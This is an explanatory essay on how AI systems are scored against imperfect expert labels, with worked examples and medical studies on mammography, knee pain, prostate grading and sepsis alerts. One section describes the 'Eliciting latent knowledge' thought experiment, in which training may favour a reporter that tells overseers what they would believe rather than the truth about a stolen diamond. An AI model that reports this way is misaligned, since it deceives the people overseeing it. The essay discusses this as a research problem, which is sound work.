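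Elangovan and colleagues' largest data set comes from breast cancer screening in Germany, where two doctors read each mammogram and a consensus decision settles any disagreement. Across about 200,000 examinations read without AI help, a commercial system fell 42 points short of the expected accuracy where the two doctors had agreed and 25 points short where they had not. This comparison is less informative than the one on CheXpert because no separate doctor read the images. The researchers instead simulated one by picking at random from the labels that had produced the majority. This simulated doctor always scores 100% on unanimous cases, so the gap there reflects only how often the system differed from the two doctors.

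In all these results, the majority label counts as correct. Elangovan and colleagues state this assumption, but it limits what their model can show. The number p is the share of experts who voted for an answer, which can differ from the probability that the answer is true. The coin model also describes a typical expert, so it doesn't limit how well other systems can match the majority. An AI system that had learned which answer most radiologists prefer could match the majority more often than a typical radiologist does. Elangovan and colleagues discuss simulations in which models reached an F1 of 67% where humans reached 57%, and argue that this gap could easily be chance in a sample of 100.

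They recommend reporting results separately for each level of expert agreement, along with the number of cases and labels at each level, and giving most weight to cases with high agreement. This helps expose a weak system but is less useful for finding one that is better than the experts. On unanimous cases, such a system can at best match the experts' score, and it loses marks if it is right when they are all wrong. Its advantage would probably be greatest on disputed cases, where comparison with the majority label can't measure it.

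### When the image does not settle the question

Experts may also disagree because the evidence is inconclusive. *Evaluating AI systems under uncertain ground truth* (Stutz, Cemgil and colleagues, 2023) separates two sources of doubt about a label. Annotation uncertainty comes from the labelling process, for example when annotators are careless, inexperienced or too few. Inherent uncertainty comes from missing information and would remain even if every annotator did the job perfectly.

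The case study uses photographs of skin problems that an AI system must sort into 419 conditions. Dermatologists gave each case a ranked list of possible diagnoses. Earlier work combined the lists by giving one point to a condition for each first place, half a point for each second place and so on, then recorded the condition with the most points as the correct answer.

In one case, six dermatologists looked at a skin growth. Two listed haemangioma, a harmless growth of blood vessels, as their first diagnosis. One listed only melanoma, a dangerous cancer, and another listed neither. If the label were "haemangioma", two systems that included it in their top three diagnoses would get the same mark, even if only one of them also mentioned melanoma.

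Stutz and colleagues replace the single label with a range of plausible ones. A statistical model uses the dermatologists' lists to generate 1,000 versions of how likely each condition is. A system's score is the share of versions whose top condition appears among its answers. In the example, the system that left out melanoma scored 0.7 under one variant of the method, and the system that included it scored 1. The evaluator has to choose how much to trust the annotators, and the versions vary less when that trust is higher. Stutz and colleagues don't claim to know the right level of trust, so they report results for a range of levels.

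At a medium level of trust, at least a quarter of the cases had no secure top diagnosis. A system's accuracy could vary by up to 4 percentage points depending on which plausible labels evaluators used, which is more than many published improvements. The ranking of four systems also changed when Stutz and colleagues required a system's top two or three conditions to match the dermatologists'. This stricter score also measures whether the alternative diagnoses are sensible, so the change is consistent with the agreement formula.

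Two dermatologists then reviewed some of the most uncertain cases. They attributed most of the disagreement to missing information or inconclusive photographs, and only a little to annotators' mistakes. The review was informal, but it suggests that treating every minority opinion as an error would be wrong here. The annotators had only the photographs and a few details about the patient, while a doctor in a clinic could ask questions or order a test.

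### What more experts and discussion can fix

If experts err independently, a majority vote removes many of their mistakes. With three experts who each err on a share q of yes-or-no cases, the vote is wrong on 3q² − 2q³ of them. The benefit shrinks quickly as the individual error rate rises:

| Each expert's error rate | Vote of 3 is wrong | Vote of 5 is wrong | Vote of 11 is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
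| 10% | 2.8% | 0.9% | 0.03% |
| 20% | 10.4% | 5.8% | 1.2% |
| 30% | 21.6% | 16.3% | 7.8% |
| 40% | 35.2% | 31.7% | 24.7% |

A perfect system would score 90% against labels from one expert with a 10% error rate, and about 97% against the majority vote of three such experts. On cases so hard that each expert errs 40% of the time, the majority vote of eleven experts is still wrong about a quarter of the time. The figures in the table hold only if the experts' errors are independent.

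*Grader variability and the importance of reference standards* (Krause, Gulshan and colleagues, 2017), an early study from Google, compared individual grading, majority voting and discussion. Three retina specialists graded photographs of the eye for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness. They first worked alone, then discussed every image on which they had differed until they agreed. Measured against that consensus, each specialist alone had found 74% to 82% of the cases of moderate or worse disease, and their majority vote had found 88%. Only discussion identified the remaining 12% (25 of 210 images). In 22 of those 25 images, the majority had seen no retinopathy at all.

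If the specialists had missed cases independently at their individual rates, the vote would have missed about 13%, close to the actual figure. But the study could hardly have shown that their misses weren't independent, because the specialists discussed only images on which they disagreed. If all three overlooked a lesion, the eye counted as healthy in the consensus.

Discussion works well when one person has noticed something and can point to it. A separate panel of three ophthalmologists also graded the images, and a retina specialist examined the 193 cases where their majority grade differed from the consensus. The most common reason, at 36%, was a missed microaneurysm, a tiny bulge in a blood vessel. Another 20% involved marks that resemble disease, such as dust on the lens. The same lens can leave the same mark on many images, so different readers may make the same mistakes, which averaging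 their grades would not remove.

Better labels also made progress easier to see. Krause and colleagues scored three versions of their AI system by AUC, the probability that a system rates a random diseased eye as more suspicious than a random healthy one. For moderate or worse disease, the versions ranked in the same order against both sets of labels, but the improvement from the oldest to the newest was 0.034 against the majority vote and 0.044 against the consensus. For mild or worse disease, sharper input images raised the AUC from 0.952 to 0.984 against the consensus but made little difference against the majority vote, probably because the sharper images revealed small lesions that the majority had missed.

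Some disagreements arose because the specialists applied different rules, not because they saw different things. The standard definitions were ambiguous in places, such as whether an eye with many haemorrhages counts as moderate or severe, and the three specialists resolved this by agreeing on more precise rules. For macular edema, a swelling at the centre of the retina, some had flagged fatty deposits within two disc diameters of the centre, while the study's protocol specified one. Agreeing on a rule makes labels consistent, but where the definitions are ambiguous, another panel could reasonably choose a different rule.

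Voting and discussion cannot add information that the image lacks. Krause and colleagues acknowledge that they used fatty deposits as a stand-in for macular edema, because a proper diagnosis generally needs stereoscopic photographs or a scan that shows the retina's thickness. A larger panel would have graded the deposits more consistently, but it could not have measured the swelling from a flat photograph.

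## Errors that experts share

Voting removes a mistake that only a few experts on a panel make, and discussion can remove one that a single expert notices, but neither helps when all the experts miss the same thing.

Suppose a panel of radiologists labels 1,000 scans and gets 80 of them wrong. In 50 of the 80, the patient has a type of lesion that none of the radiologists recognises. The other 30 errors are random slips. Of two AI systems that read the same scans, System A misses the same 50 lesions and labels every other scan correctly, while System B labels all 1,000 correctly.

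| | Scans | System A matches the label | System B matches the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label is correct | 920 | 920 | 920 |
| Every reader missed the lesion | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Random slip in the label | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| **Agreement** | | **97%** | **92%** |
| **True accuracy** | | **95%** | **100%** |

System A scores five points higher because of the 50 scans it gets wrong. If a system with true accuracy a makes no mistakes except those it shares with the labels, and the labels are wrong on a share e of cases, then

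agreement = (1 − e) + (1 − a)

so each copied mistake adds as much to agreement as it takes away from accuracy. System A could even afford some mistakes of its own. If it also misread 49 of the correctly labelled scans, it would be right on 901 scans and agree with 921 labels, one more than System B.

The usual remedies for random error make the problem worse here. A larger test set only makes the five-point gap more certain. A larger or more careful panel might eliminate the 30 random slips, and then System A would score 100% and System B 95%. A perfect system is also no longer guaranteed to score highest, because these radiologists never label this lesion correctly.

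The argument has three premises:

1. Whether a patient has the lesion is a fact, whatever the radiologists think.
2. Experts make some of the same mistakes.
3. A system can copy those mistakes or avoid them.

If all three are true, agreement can rank a less accurate system above a more accurate one. The first is safe to assume for tumours and anything else a biopsy or measurement could settle, even if nobody carries it out. It is more doubtful for essay quality, where informed opinion may be part of what makes a judgement correct. The other two need evidence.

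### Do experts make the same mistakes?

Some software engineers hoped to make critical systems safer by having several teams write the same program separately, assuming the versions would fail at different times. Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in 1986 by running 27 such versions through a million tests each, as Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026) recount in *Complementary Vulnerabilities*. The versions failed together substantially more often than independent programs would have. Eckhardt and Lee had explained the year before that this should happen because some inputs are harder than others for everyone.

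Hard cases can reverse a ranking only when most experts get them wrong in the same way. If only a minority of doctors misread a scan, a large panel can outvote them. But if each of eleven doctors independently has a 70% chance of misreading it, their majority vote is wrong 92% of the time, and adding doctors makes it worse.

There is some evidence that doctors have such blind spots. In *Diagnosing Physician Error*, Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2022) found that doctors both over-test and under-test for heart attacks. Financial incentives can't easily explain both, so the researchers attribute the pattern to systematic errors of judgement. Their evidence about the cause is only suggestive, but it indicates that doctors use too simple a model of risk and give too much weight to typical symptoms such as chest pain. Doctors who share that habit would tend to overlook the same patients, those whose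 heart attacks don't look typical.

Ordinary people also share persistent mistakes. Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, asked 142 people simple questions about everyday events. In one, a bowl of soup is on the table and somebody turns on the stove. The soup should get colder, but people frequently answered that it gets warmer. The researchers later asked a second group of 70 people to retry the questions they had answered wrongly. Participants tended to repeat their errors and sometimes defended them, so inattention is not the main explanation.

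How much error people share seems to depend on the field. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) cites earlier research showing that the correlation between two human forecasters' errors is typically only 0.1 to 0.3, so a crowd of forecasters can cancel out many of its members' mistakes. Knowing whether the same is true of a panel of radiologists would require measuring how correlated their errors are.

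### What imitation removes

A statistical model of an expert's judgements can be more accurate than the expert. Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, reanalysed the judgements of 29 clinical psychologists on 861 psychiatric patients. The psychologists had used each patient's scores on a personality questionnaire to rate how likely the patient was to be psychotic rather than neurotic. For each psychologist, Goldberg found the weighted sum of the 11 questionnaire scores that best predicted that psychologist's ratings. The models were built without any information about the patients' diagnoses, yet 25 of the 29 predicted the diagnoses better than the psychologists they were based on.

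The explanation is that people are inconsistent. A tired or distracted psychologist may rate the same profile differently on different days, while a formula always gives the same answer. A formula fitted to the psychologist's ratings keeps their usual strategy and discards the fluctuations. It also discards any insight that a weighted sum can't express, but in this task the gain from consistency was larger than that loss. *The robust beauty of improper linear models in decision making* later presented evidence that even equal weights can beat clinical intuition.

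The average correlation with the true diagnosis rose modestly, from 0.28 for the psychologists to 0.31 for their models. The average of all 29 psychologists' ratings had a correlation of 0.35, and a model of that average had 0.33. Averaging had already removed most of the random fluctuation, so the model had little left to remove.

Goldberg's equations also show how much error was left. The accuracy of such a model is the product of two numbers:

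correlation with the diagnosis = G × R

R, the highest correlation that any weighted sum of the 11 scores could reach, was 0.46. G measures how closely the predictions of a psychologist's model follow those of that ideal sum, and would be 1 if the psychologist had weighted the scores perfectly. For the typical psychologist's model, G was 0.68. If the psychologists had misjudged the weights in unrelated ways, averaging 29 of them would have raised G to about 0.98. It rose only to 0.72, so they must have misjudged the weights in much the same way. Goldberg quotes a 1965 passage in which Cronbach and Gleser foresaw that if judges share misconceptions about what a piece of information is worth, a model of the judges will have them too.

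Neural networks trained on human behaviour can also outperform the people they learn from. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained three models to predict the next move in online chess games, using only games by players rated up to 1000, 1300 and 1500 respectively. The models limited to 1000 and 1300 both played at a rating of around 1500.

The models outperformed the players they were trained on only at a low "temperature", a setting that controls how a model chooses among possible moves. At a temperature of 1, the model picks each move about as often as the players did. Zhang and colleagues prove that, in their idealised setting, such a model can't outperform the best player in its data. Near a temperature of 0, it always picks the move it considers most probable, which amounts to a majority vote among the players. The model then outperforms every individual player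 if the vote does, which requires the players' mistakes to differ.

A model trained to imitate human players can make their shared errors more often than they do, because at low temperature it always plays the most common move. If 40% of players find the best move in a position and the others spread evenly over six bad ones, the model always plays the best move. But if the other 60% all make the same mistake, the model makes it every time.

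The model trained on games by players rated up to 1500 failed to outperform them. Zhang and colleagues suspect that its training games were too similar, and they found that moves became less varied as the rating limit rose. They could measure this only in common positions, mostly near the start or end of a game, so the explanation is plausible but unproven. When a model does outperform the players it learned from, they describe the effect as "just denoising of errors" and say it is no evidence that a model can find solutions beyond a human expert.

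### When imitation can correct a common mistake

In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe two ways besides voting for an imitator to surpass its sources. They trained language models on text that simulated experts wrote about a fictional world. When the experts' errors were independent, the models benefited from the same voting effect as the chess models. With 100 experts who each knew 20% of the facts, a model answered more than 80% of questions correctly. But Abreu and colleagues note that people who aren't experts on a topic often share misconceptions about it, so voting may not remove them.

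A model can learn the right answer even when most experts are wrong, if people write mostly about what they know. Most doctors may be wrong about a rare disease, but if the few specialists who understand it write most of the papers on it, the correct view will be the most common one in the data. A model can also combine facts when no single expert knows all of them. In one experiment, a model correctly answered 34% of questions that required knowledge from two different specialists, compared with 20% for a simple guessing rule. When it could write out the intermediate step, it answered over 60% correctly.

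Imitation can overcome a misconception that most people hold, provided better-informed people supply most of the data on that subject. This doesn't help with the lesion in the scan example, because no reader recognises it. Combining facts might help in principle, but the simulated experts in that experiment never stated anything false, so the model only had to fill gaps in their knowledge and never had to correct a mistake they all made.

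### Why training can favour the copy

If the training labels contain experts' mistakes, training penalises a system for giving the right answer in those cases, even if the system is powerful enough to notice the mistakes. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, explains this with a thought experiment. An AI system protects a diamond in a vault, and people check on the diamond through a camera. Some plans would let a thief take the diamond while the camera continues to show it. The developers therefore train part of the system, called the reporter, to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there, using people's answers as the training labels.

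Training could produce either of two reporters. A "direct translator" expresses the system's inferences about the vault in human terms. A "human simulator" predicts what a person would conclude from the video. If people answer every training question correctly, both reporters fit the labels equally well. If people make any mistakes, the human simulator fits better because it reproduces them.

In the scan example, System A behaves like a human simulator and System B like a direct translator. If the 1,000 scans were training data, System A would differ from 30 labels and System B from 80, so training would push a network towards behaving like System A. Christiano and colleagues designed the vault as a worst-case scenario to find flaws in training methods, and it doesn't show how often real training produces human simulators.

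Medical records can cause the same problem without anyone labelling cases for a computer. Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2017), in *Does Machine Learning Automate Moral Hazard and Error?*, warn that health data measure both patients' characteristics and their outcomes imperfectly. An algorithm trained on such data can reproduce and even magnify existing errors. For example, if doctors don't test a patient, a mild heart attack may never appear in the record. A program that learns from recorded diagnoses would then treat similar patients as healthy.

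A system can also pick up an expert's errors after training, by seeing the expert's answer. Amoei and colleagues cite a later analysis of a randomised trial in which a language model and a doctor each listed possible diagnoses. The model's list included all of the doctor's diagnoses in 48% of cases when it answered second, compared with 3% when it answered first. The analysis covered only 58 cases, but the difference is large.

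Other systems avoid many common human mistakes. Studdiford and Lupyan also put their everyday questions to 46 language models. Gemma-4-12b, a fairly small model, best matched people's pattern of right and wrong answers. It was right 61% of the time, compared with 71% for the human participants. DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.2 reached 90% and 87% but resembled people less. Ranking these three models by their resemblance to people would therefore put the least accurate one first. Studdiford and Lupyan measured resemblance by how well a model's performance tracked people's accuracy, which isn't quite the same as agreement with a majority label, but their results still support the premise that systems can either copy people's errors or avoid them. Training a system on patients' outcomes instead of doctors' opinions, as researchers have done for knee pain, can help it avoid them.

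### Measuring the overlap

Two accurate readers agree on most cases even if their errors have nothing to do with each other, so high agreement alone doesn't prove copying. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, correct for this with a measure called error consistency. It is kappa applied to whether each reader is right or wrong, instead of to the answers themselves. For two readers with true accuracies p and q,

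expected overlap = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

Overlap is the share of cases on which both readers are right or both are wrong. Error consistency is 0 when the readers' errors coincide only as often as they would by chance, and 1 when the readers always fail on the same cases.

System A and the panel have an observed overlap of 0.97 and an expected overlap of 0.95 × 0.92 + 0.05 × 0.08, or 0.878. Their error consistency is therefore (0.97 − 0.878) / (1 − 0.878), or about 0.75. System B's error consistency with the panel is 0 because it makes no errors. The measure clearly shows that System A is the one that copies, but only an evaluator who knows the correct answers can calculate it.

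The same overlap determines whether agreement is a safe minimum for true accuracy. Xu and colleagues prove that it is, and their main assumption is that when the panel is wrong, the system is right more often than it gives any particular wrong answer. System A breaks this assumption. It repeats 50 of the panel's 80 errors and answers the other 30 questions correctly, so its agreement of 97% overstates its true accuracy by two points.

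Geirhos and colleagues compared people with the image-recognition networks of 2020 and found that the networks shared many errors with one another but shared errors with people little more often than chance would predict. *LAION-C* (2025) reports error consistencies of 0.15 to 0.45 between people and more recent vision models. The two studies used different images, so they aren't firm evidence of a trend, but some overlap between models' errors and people's now seems normal.

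Amoei and colleagues want hospitals to measure how often a language model and their doctors make errors on the same cases before they adopt the model. A hospital would run the model on cases that its doctors had already judged unaided, then count how often both were right, only the doctor was wrong, only the model was wrong, or both were wrong. In their hypothetical audit of 1,000 cases, doctors are wrong on 9.5% and the model on 7.5%. If these errors were independent, both would be wrong on 0.71% of cases, but both are wrong on 1.5%, about twice as many. If the errors of System A and the panel were independent, both would be wrong on 0.4% of scans, but both are wrong on 5%.

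Such a large overlap is easy to detect, but detecting a small one takes a lot of data. Amoei and colleagues suggest rejecting a model if joint errors exceed 1.2 times the number expected by chance. At the error rates in their example, a model whose errors were independent would clearly pass this test in only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases and 60% of audits with 20,000. They know of no hospital that has published a count of joint errors for its own cases. They cite a comparison based on 2,133 written case descriptions, in which doctors' errors differed from models' errors more than the models' errors differed from one another. This suggests that the models had not simply copied the doctors' mistakes.

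### When the experts are other models

On questions with several possible answers, two readers who are both wrong agree only if they choose the same wrong answer. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often this happens among 71 language models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions with four options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies.

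Kim and colleagues then used some of the models' answers as reference labels for the others. The correct answers were known, so the resulting scores could be checked against each model's true accuracy. Each judge tended to overrate models less accurate than itself and underrate more accurate ones, because its labels marked correct answers as wrong on the questions it had got wrong. If errors were independent and spread evenly over the three wrong options, imperfect labels would lower the expected score of every model that does better than guessing. The overrated models must therefore have gained from mistakes they shared with the judge.

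Using several models as a panel doesn't remove the problem. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed on a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 answered correctly on 98.4% of questions, but the others often outvoted it. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, the errors of three leading models on 568 forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77, far above the usual range for human forecasters.

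The mistakes can be most alike where a judge is most confident. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with a cheaper type of grading model. On 84 of the most confident errors by one of the cheaper graders, the language models gave the same wrong grade in 96% of their verdicts, compared with about 50% expected from their general grading habits. An evaluator who asked the language models to check those 84 grades would have found almost unanimous support for them, even though all were wrong.

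## Medical diagnosis: expert opinion against patient outcomes

What later happens to a patient sometimes reveals a mistake that asking more doctors would not, because they would all make it. For example, a biopsy may find a tumour they all missed, or a patient they all thought healthy may come back ill. An outcome label records such an event instead of an opinion, so a system can get credit for being right where the doctors were wrong.

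Doctors also face this problem outside AI, whenever a new blood test or scan is better than the one they already trust.

### When a new test is better than the standard

Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have a disease. The current reference standard finds 70 of them and raises no false alarms. A new test finds 95, including 27 of the 30 that the standard missed, and raises 9 false alarms among the 900 healthy patients. Researchers who treat the standard as the truth would fill in this two-by-two table:

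| | Standard: disease | Standard: no disease |
|---|---|---|
| **New test: disease** | 68 | 36 |
| **New test: no disease** | 2 | 894 |

The 36 patients at the top right count as false positives, although 27 of them are ill. Here is how that affects the usual measures:

| | Against the standard | Against the truth |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (share of sick patients found) | 97.1% | 95% |
| Specificity (share of healthy patients cleared) | 96.1% | 99% |
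| Share of positive results that are right | 65.4% | 91.3% |
| Share of all results that are right | 96.2% | 98.6% |

The old standard is right on only 97% of patients, so the new test is better. But a doctor who read the first table would think that a third of the new test's positive results were false alarms, when fewer than one in ten are. The same four numbers could also come from a worse test that actually raised 36 false alarms.

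*Addressing the need for economic modelling*, a set of recommendations for studies of diagnostic tests, warns that recording a correct diagnosis as false will distort later estimates of whether the test is worth its cost. One remedy is a composite reference standard, which combines several imperfect tests. For pneumonia caused by one common bacterium, for example, researchers often combine cultures from blood, sputum and other samples. Another is a latent class model, which estimates accuracy without treating any single test as the truth.

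An imperfect standard causes less error when researchers only want to know which of two new tests is better. In the simulations in *A general framework for comparative Bayesian meta-analysis of diagnostic studies*, the estimated differences in sensitivity and specificity were usually fairly close to the true differences. Strong bias arose only when one test's errors were strongly correlated with the standard's errors and the other test's were not. Such a correlation gave System A an advantage over System B in the earlier scan example.

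In many diagnostic studies, a panel of experts sets the standard that a new test is judged against. *Use of expert panels to define the reference standard in diagnostic research* (2013) reviewed 81 such studies, mostly in psychiatry and heart disease. Three quarters of the panels had three or fewer members. Only 31% of the studies kept the new test's result from the panel. A panel that sees the result may be swayed by it, which would inflate the agreement between the test and the panel. Readers often couldn't judge how serious this was, because 83% of the studies left out at least one important detail of how the panel worked.

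### A fair umpire for the disagreements

Glasziou, Irwig and Deeks (2008), in *When Should a New Test Become the Current Reference Standard?*, propose comparing tests by their consequences for patients when the true diagnosis is unknown, instead of trying to estimate each test's accuracy. They give three principles for doing so.

The first is to look at the patients on whom the two tests disagree, 38 in the example. Both tests give the same result for the other 962, so those results can't show which test is more accurate. Among the 38, the new test is right for 27 and the standard for 11. That difference of 16 patients in 1,000 is the whole gap between 98.6% and 97%.

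The second principle is to settle these disagreements with an umpire, a further test that is fair to both sides but need not be perfect. Suppose a third test is much less accurate than the other two. It is right 80% of the time for both sick and healthy patients, and its errors are independent of theirs. It will be positive for about 80% of the patients who are positive on both tests and about 20% of those who are negative on both. Among the 36 patients who are positive only on the new test, it will be positive for about 65%. That is three quarters of the way from 20% to 80%, which implies that about three quarters of the 36 are ill. This matches the true figure of 27.

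A check on the expert standard fails if it misses the same things the standard misses. For example, if the standard is one radiologist's reading of an X-ray, a second radiologist's reading of the same X-ray is a poor check, because both radiologists may overlook the same thing.

Under the third principle, umpires can also include the patient's prognosis, response to treatment, and past exposure to a known cause of the disease. Some patients may test positive only on the new test. If they recover when treated for the disease, and similar untreated patients don't, the new test has probably detected something real.

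On these principles, a new test should replace the standard when a fair umpire favors it and patients benefit from the change. The umpire can favor a test that doesn't benefit patients. In the example, the new test adds 27 correct diagnoses, but also 9 false alarms and 2 missed patients. Patients benefit overall if the disease is dangerous and the follow-up is a blood test, but the change may do more harm than good if the disease is mild and the follow-up is surgery.

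A recent breast screening trial, ScreenTrustMRI, investigated disagreements of this kind by studying women whose mammograms were negative but whom an AI system rated at high risk of breast cancer. *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI* (Hall, 2026) reports that the women who had an extra MRI scan had a more than fivefold lower rate of what the trial called "early detection failure". If the AI's warnings had been baseless, the extra scans would have found few cancers. The result doesn't show how much the AI contributed by choosing these women, since MRI might also find cancers in women the AI rated as low-risk.

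### Knee pain and prostate cancer deaths

When there is no agreed gold standard, Mermel accepts a proxy as the reference standard if it correlates highly with the clinical outcome. Experts' grades often serve as such a proxy, and some studies have tested how well the grades and an AI system each predict patient outcomes.

Radiologists grade osteoarthritis of the knee on the Kellgren–Lawrence scale, which is based on decades-old research on white British populations. Many patients with low grades are in severe pain. To find out whether the scale misses physical causes of that pain, researchers trained a neural network to predict each patient's self-reported pain score from the X-ray alone. They used 25,049 X-rays from 2,877 American patients for training and development, and tested the network on 11,320 X-rays from another 1,295 patients.

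Black patients reported worse pain than other patients, by 10.6 points on a scale with a standard deviation of about 16. Among patients with the same radiologists' grade, the difference was still 9.7 points, so the grade accounted for only 9% of the gap. The network's predictions accounted for 43%. Some of the unexplained pain therefore seems to come from features that are visible on an X-ray but missing from the standard grading scale. Evaluating the network by its agreement with the radiologists' grades would have counted its use of those features as error.

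However, neither measure predicts pain well. The network explained 16% of the variation in patients' pain scores, and the grade explained 10%. *Absence of pain in subjects with advanced radiographic knee osteoarthritis* examined three groups of people and found that between 5.9% and 31.2% of those with the worst grade reported no pain. The network predicts pain better than the scale does, but this doesn't mean it measures joint damage better.

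If doctors used the network's predictions instead of the grade to select patients for knee replacement, the share of Black patients' knees that qualified would rise from 11% to 22%. The researchers couldn't test whether surgery would relieve these patients' pain, and they don't know which features of the knee the network relies on.

Death from prostate cancer is a less subjective outcome. Pathologists examine a tumour's growth patterns under the microscope and assign it to one of five Grade Groups, which help doctors choose treatment. Pathologists disagree with one another on 30–50% of cases. *Predicting prostate cancer specific-mortality with artificial intelligence-based Gleason grading* (Wulczyn, Nagpal and colleagues, 2021) compared how well pathologists' grades and an AI system's grades predicted death from the disease among patients who had their prostates removed at an Austrian hospital.

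The system works in two stages:

1. A neural network sorts small patches of each image into healthy tissue or one of three growth patterns. It learned to do this from 112 million patches that pathologists had labelled, from other hospitals.
2. A statistical model turns the percentage of each pattern into a risk score. Wulczyn and colleagues fitted this model to deaths in the Austrian group, leaving out each patient in turn when scoring that patient.

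The researchers measured success by the C-index, roughly the probability that, of two patients, the one who died of the cancer sooner had the higher risk score. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance. For the 1,517 patients with a grade in the original report, the C-index was 0.79 for the pathologists' grades and 0.87 for the system's scores. When the researchers sorted the system's scores into five groups of the same sizes as the pathologists' groups, its C-index was still 0.85.

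The patients on whom the system and the pathologists disagreed are the most informative. Pathologists had put 436 patients in the three highest Grade Groups, and the system placed 181 of these in its two lowest risk groups. An evaluation against the pathologists' grades would have counted all 181 as mistakes, but none of these patients died of prostate cancer.

Only 53 of the 1,517 patients died of the disease, so the size of the system's lead is uncertain (0.08, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.01 to 0.15). Fitting the second stage to this hospital's deaths may have helped the system, although Wulczyn and colleagues report similar results when they converted the percentages directly into Grade Groups. The study compared the system with routine reports from a period when the grading rules were changing, and specialists in prostate pathology might have done better.

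The network had learned the patterns from pathologists, so part of its lead may come from applying their rules more consistently than they do, as Goldberg's formulas did with the psychologists' rules. Researchers can also build the grades themselves from outcomes. *Artificial intelligence unravels interpretable malignancy grades of prostate cancer on histology images* did this with 2,647 patients followed for at least ten years, and its four risk groups predicted outcomes better than the current five.

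### Mammograms and the cancers found later

In British breast screening, two people read each mammogram and women return every three years. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, ran a Google system on the past mammograms of 115,973 women and followed their records for 39 months. They could therefore count cancers that the original readers found, cancers that appeared before the next screening, and cancers found at the next screening:

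| When doctors found the cancer | Cancers | Share the AI flagged on the first mammogram |
|---|---|---|
| At the first screening | 876 | 91.3% |
| Between screenings | 336 | 25.0% |
| At the next screening | 789 | 25.1% |
| **All** | **2,001** | **54.1%** |

If only the cancers in the first row counted, the AI would be scored as missing 9% of cancers and could get no credit for finding any that the readers missed. Its flags on about 280 women whose cancers doctors found later would also count as false alarms. With the full follow-up, the AI found 54.1% of cancers and the first human reader found 43.7%.

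Part of this lead comes from the AI's lower threshold for calling women back. It would have called back 6.5% of women for further tests, compared with 5.5% for the first reader. For every 1,000 women, it would have caught almost two more cancers and raised eight or nine more false alarms. But the lower threshold can't be the whole explanation, because a system that called back 6.5% of women at random would have flagged only about 6.5% of the later cancers. The AI also didn't always flag cancers for the right reason, since it marked the correct breast in 88% of the between-screening cancers it caught and the exact lesion in only 58%.

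The MASAI trial in Sweden tested AI in actual use, randomly assigning 105,934 women to one of two kinds of screening between April 2021 and December 2022. In one group, two radiologists read every mammogram without AI. In the other, an AI system determined whether one or two radiologists read each mammogram, and helped them spot suspicious areas. The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening and before the next one, or within two years if no further screening is due.

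*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results. The detection rates in the first row come from a review, *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, which also reports a 44.2% reduction in the radiologists' reading workload.

| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
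| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The researchers designed the trial to check that AI support would not raise the interval cancer rate by more than 20%, and the result met that criterion. The rate was 12% lower with AI, but the confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the trial doesn't establish a reduction. It does show that radiologists with AI can do at least about as well as two radiologists without it, with much less work. The trial did not directly measure the AI's accuracy on its own, because radiologists read every mammogram in both groups.

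### Sepsis alerts and the doctor's own suspicion

Scoring a system against outcome labels can still be misleading if its inputs include the doctors' reaction to the patient. For example, many US hospitals run software that checks the electronic record every few minutes to estimate each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The usual test is whether the risk score rises before the patient meets the formal criteria for sepsis.

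Doctors have often begun treatment by the time a patient meets the criteria for sepsis. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) tested the model using only predictions made before treatment began. In 84.8% of the sepsis cases, signs of treatment came before the patient met the criteria, according to 2 Minute Medicine's *Artificial intelligence prediction model demonstrates limited potential for early sepsis detection* (2024). The model's performance dropped most when the researchers counted only predictions from before doctors ordered a blood culture, the test for bacteria in the blood. Doctors order a culture when they suspect infection, so a model that uses the order as data can appear to predict sepsis when it is only picking up the doctor's suspicion. In Smith's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection*, Tjandra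 explains that such a model can score well without helping doctors in practice.

Newer models seem to depend less on this. The first version of the sepsis model sold by Epic, a supplier of hospital record systems, used antibiotics as an input. Epic released a revised version in 2022. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested the revised version on 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems. The model's AUC, the measure that Krause and colleagues used for eye disease, ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 across the four systems. It fell only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90, when they counted only predictions made before the first order for antibiotics, a culture or a lactate test.

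*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* found little or no drop in performance after excluding predictions made after orders for cultures and antibiotics. But for one definition of sepsis, the AUC fell to 0.75 when predictions made after the first lactate order were excluded. Doctors can reveal their suspicion of sepsis in several ways, and a study that accounts for only some of them may still overstate the model's performance.

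A good AUC also doesn't make an alert useful. When the revised Epic model's threshold was set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, only 13–26% of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

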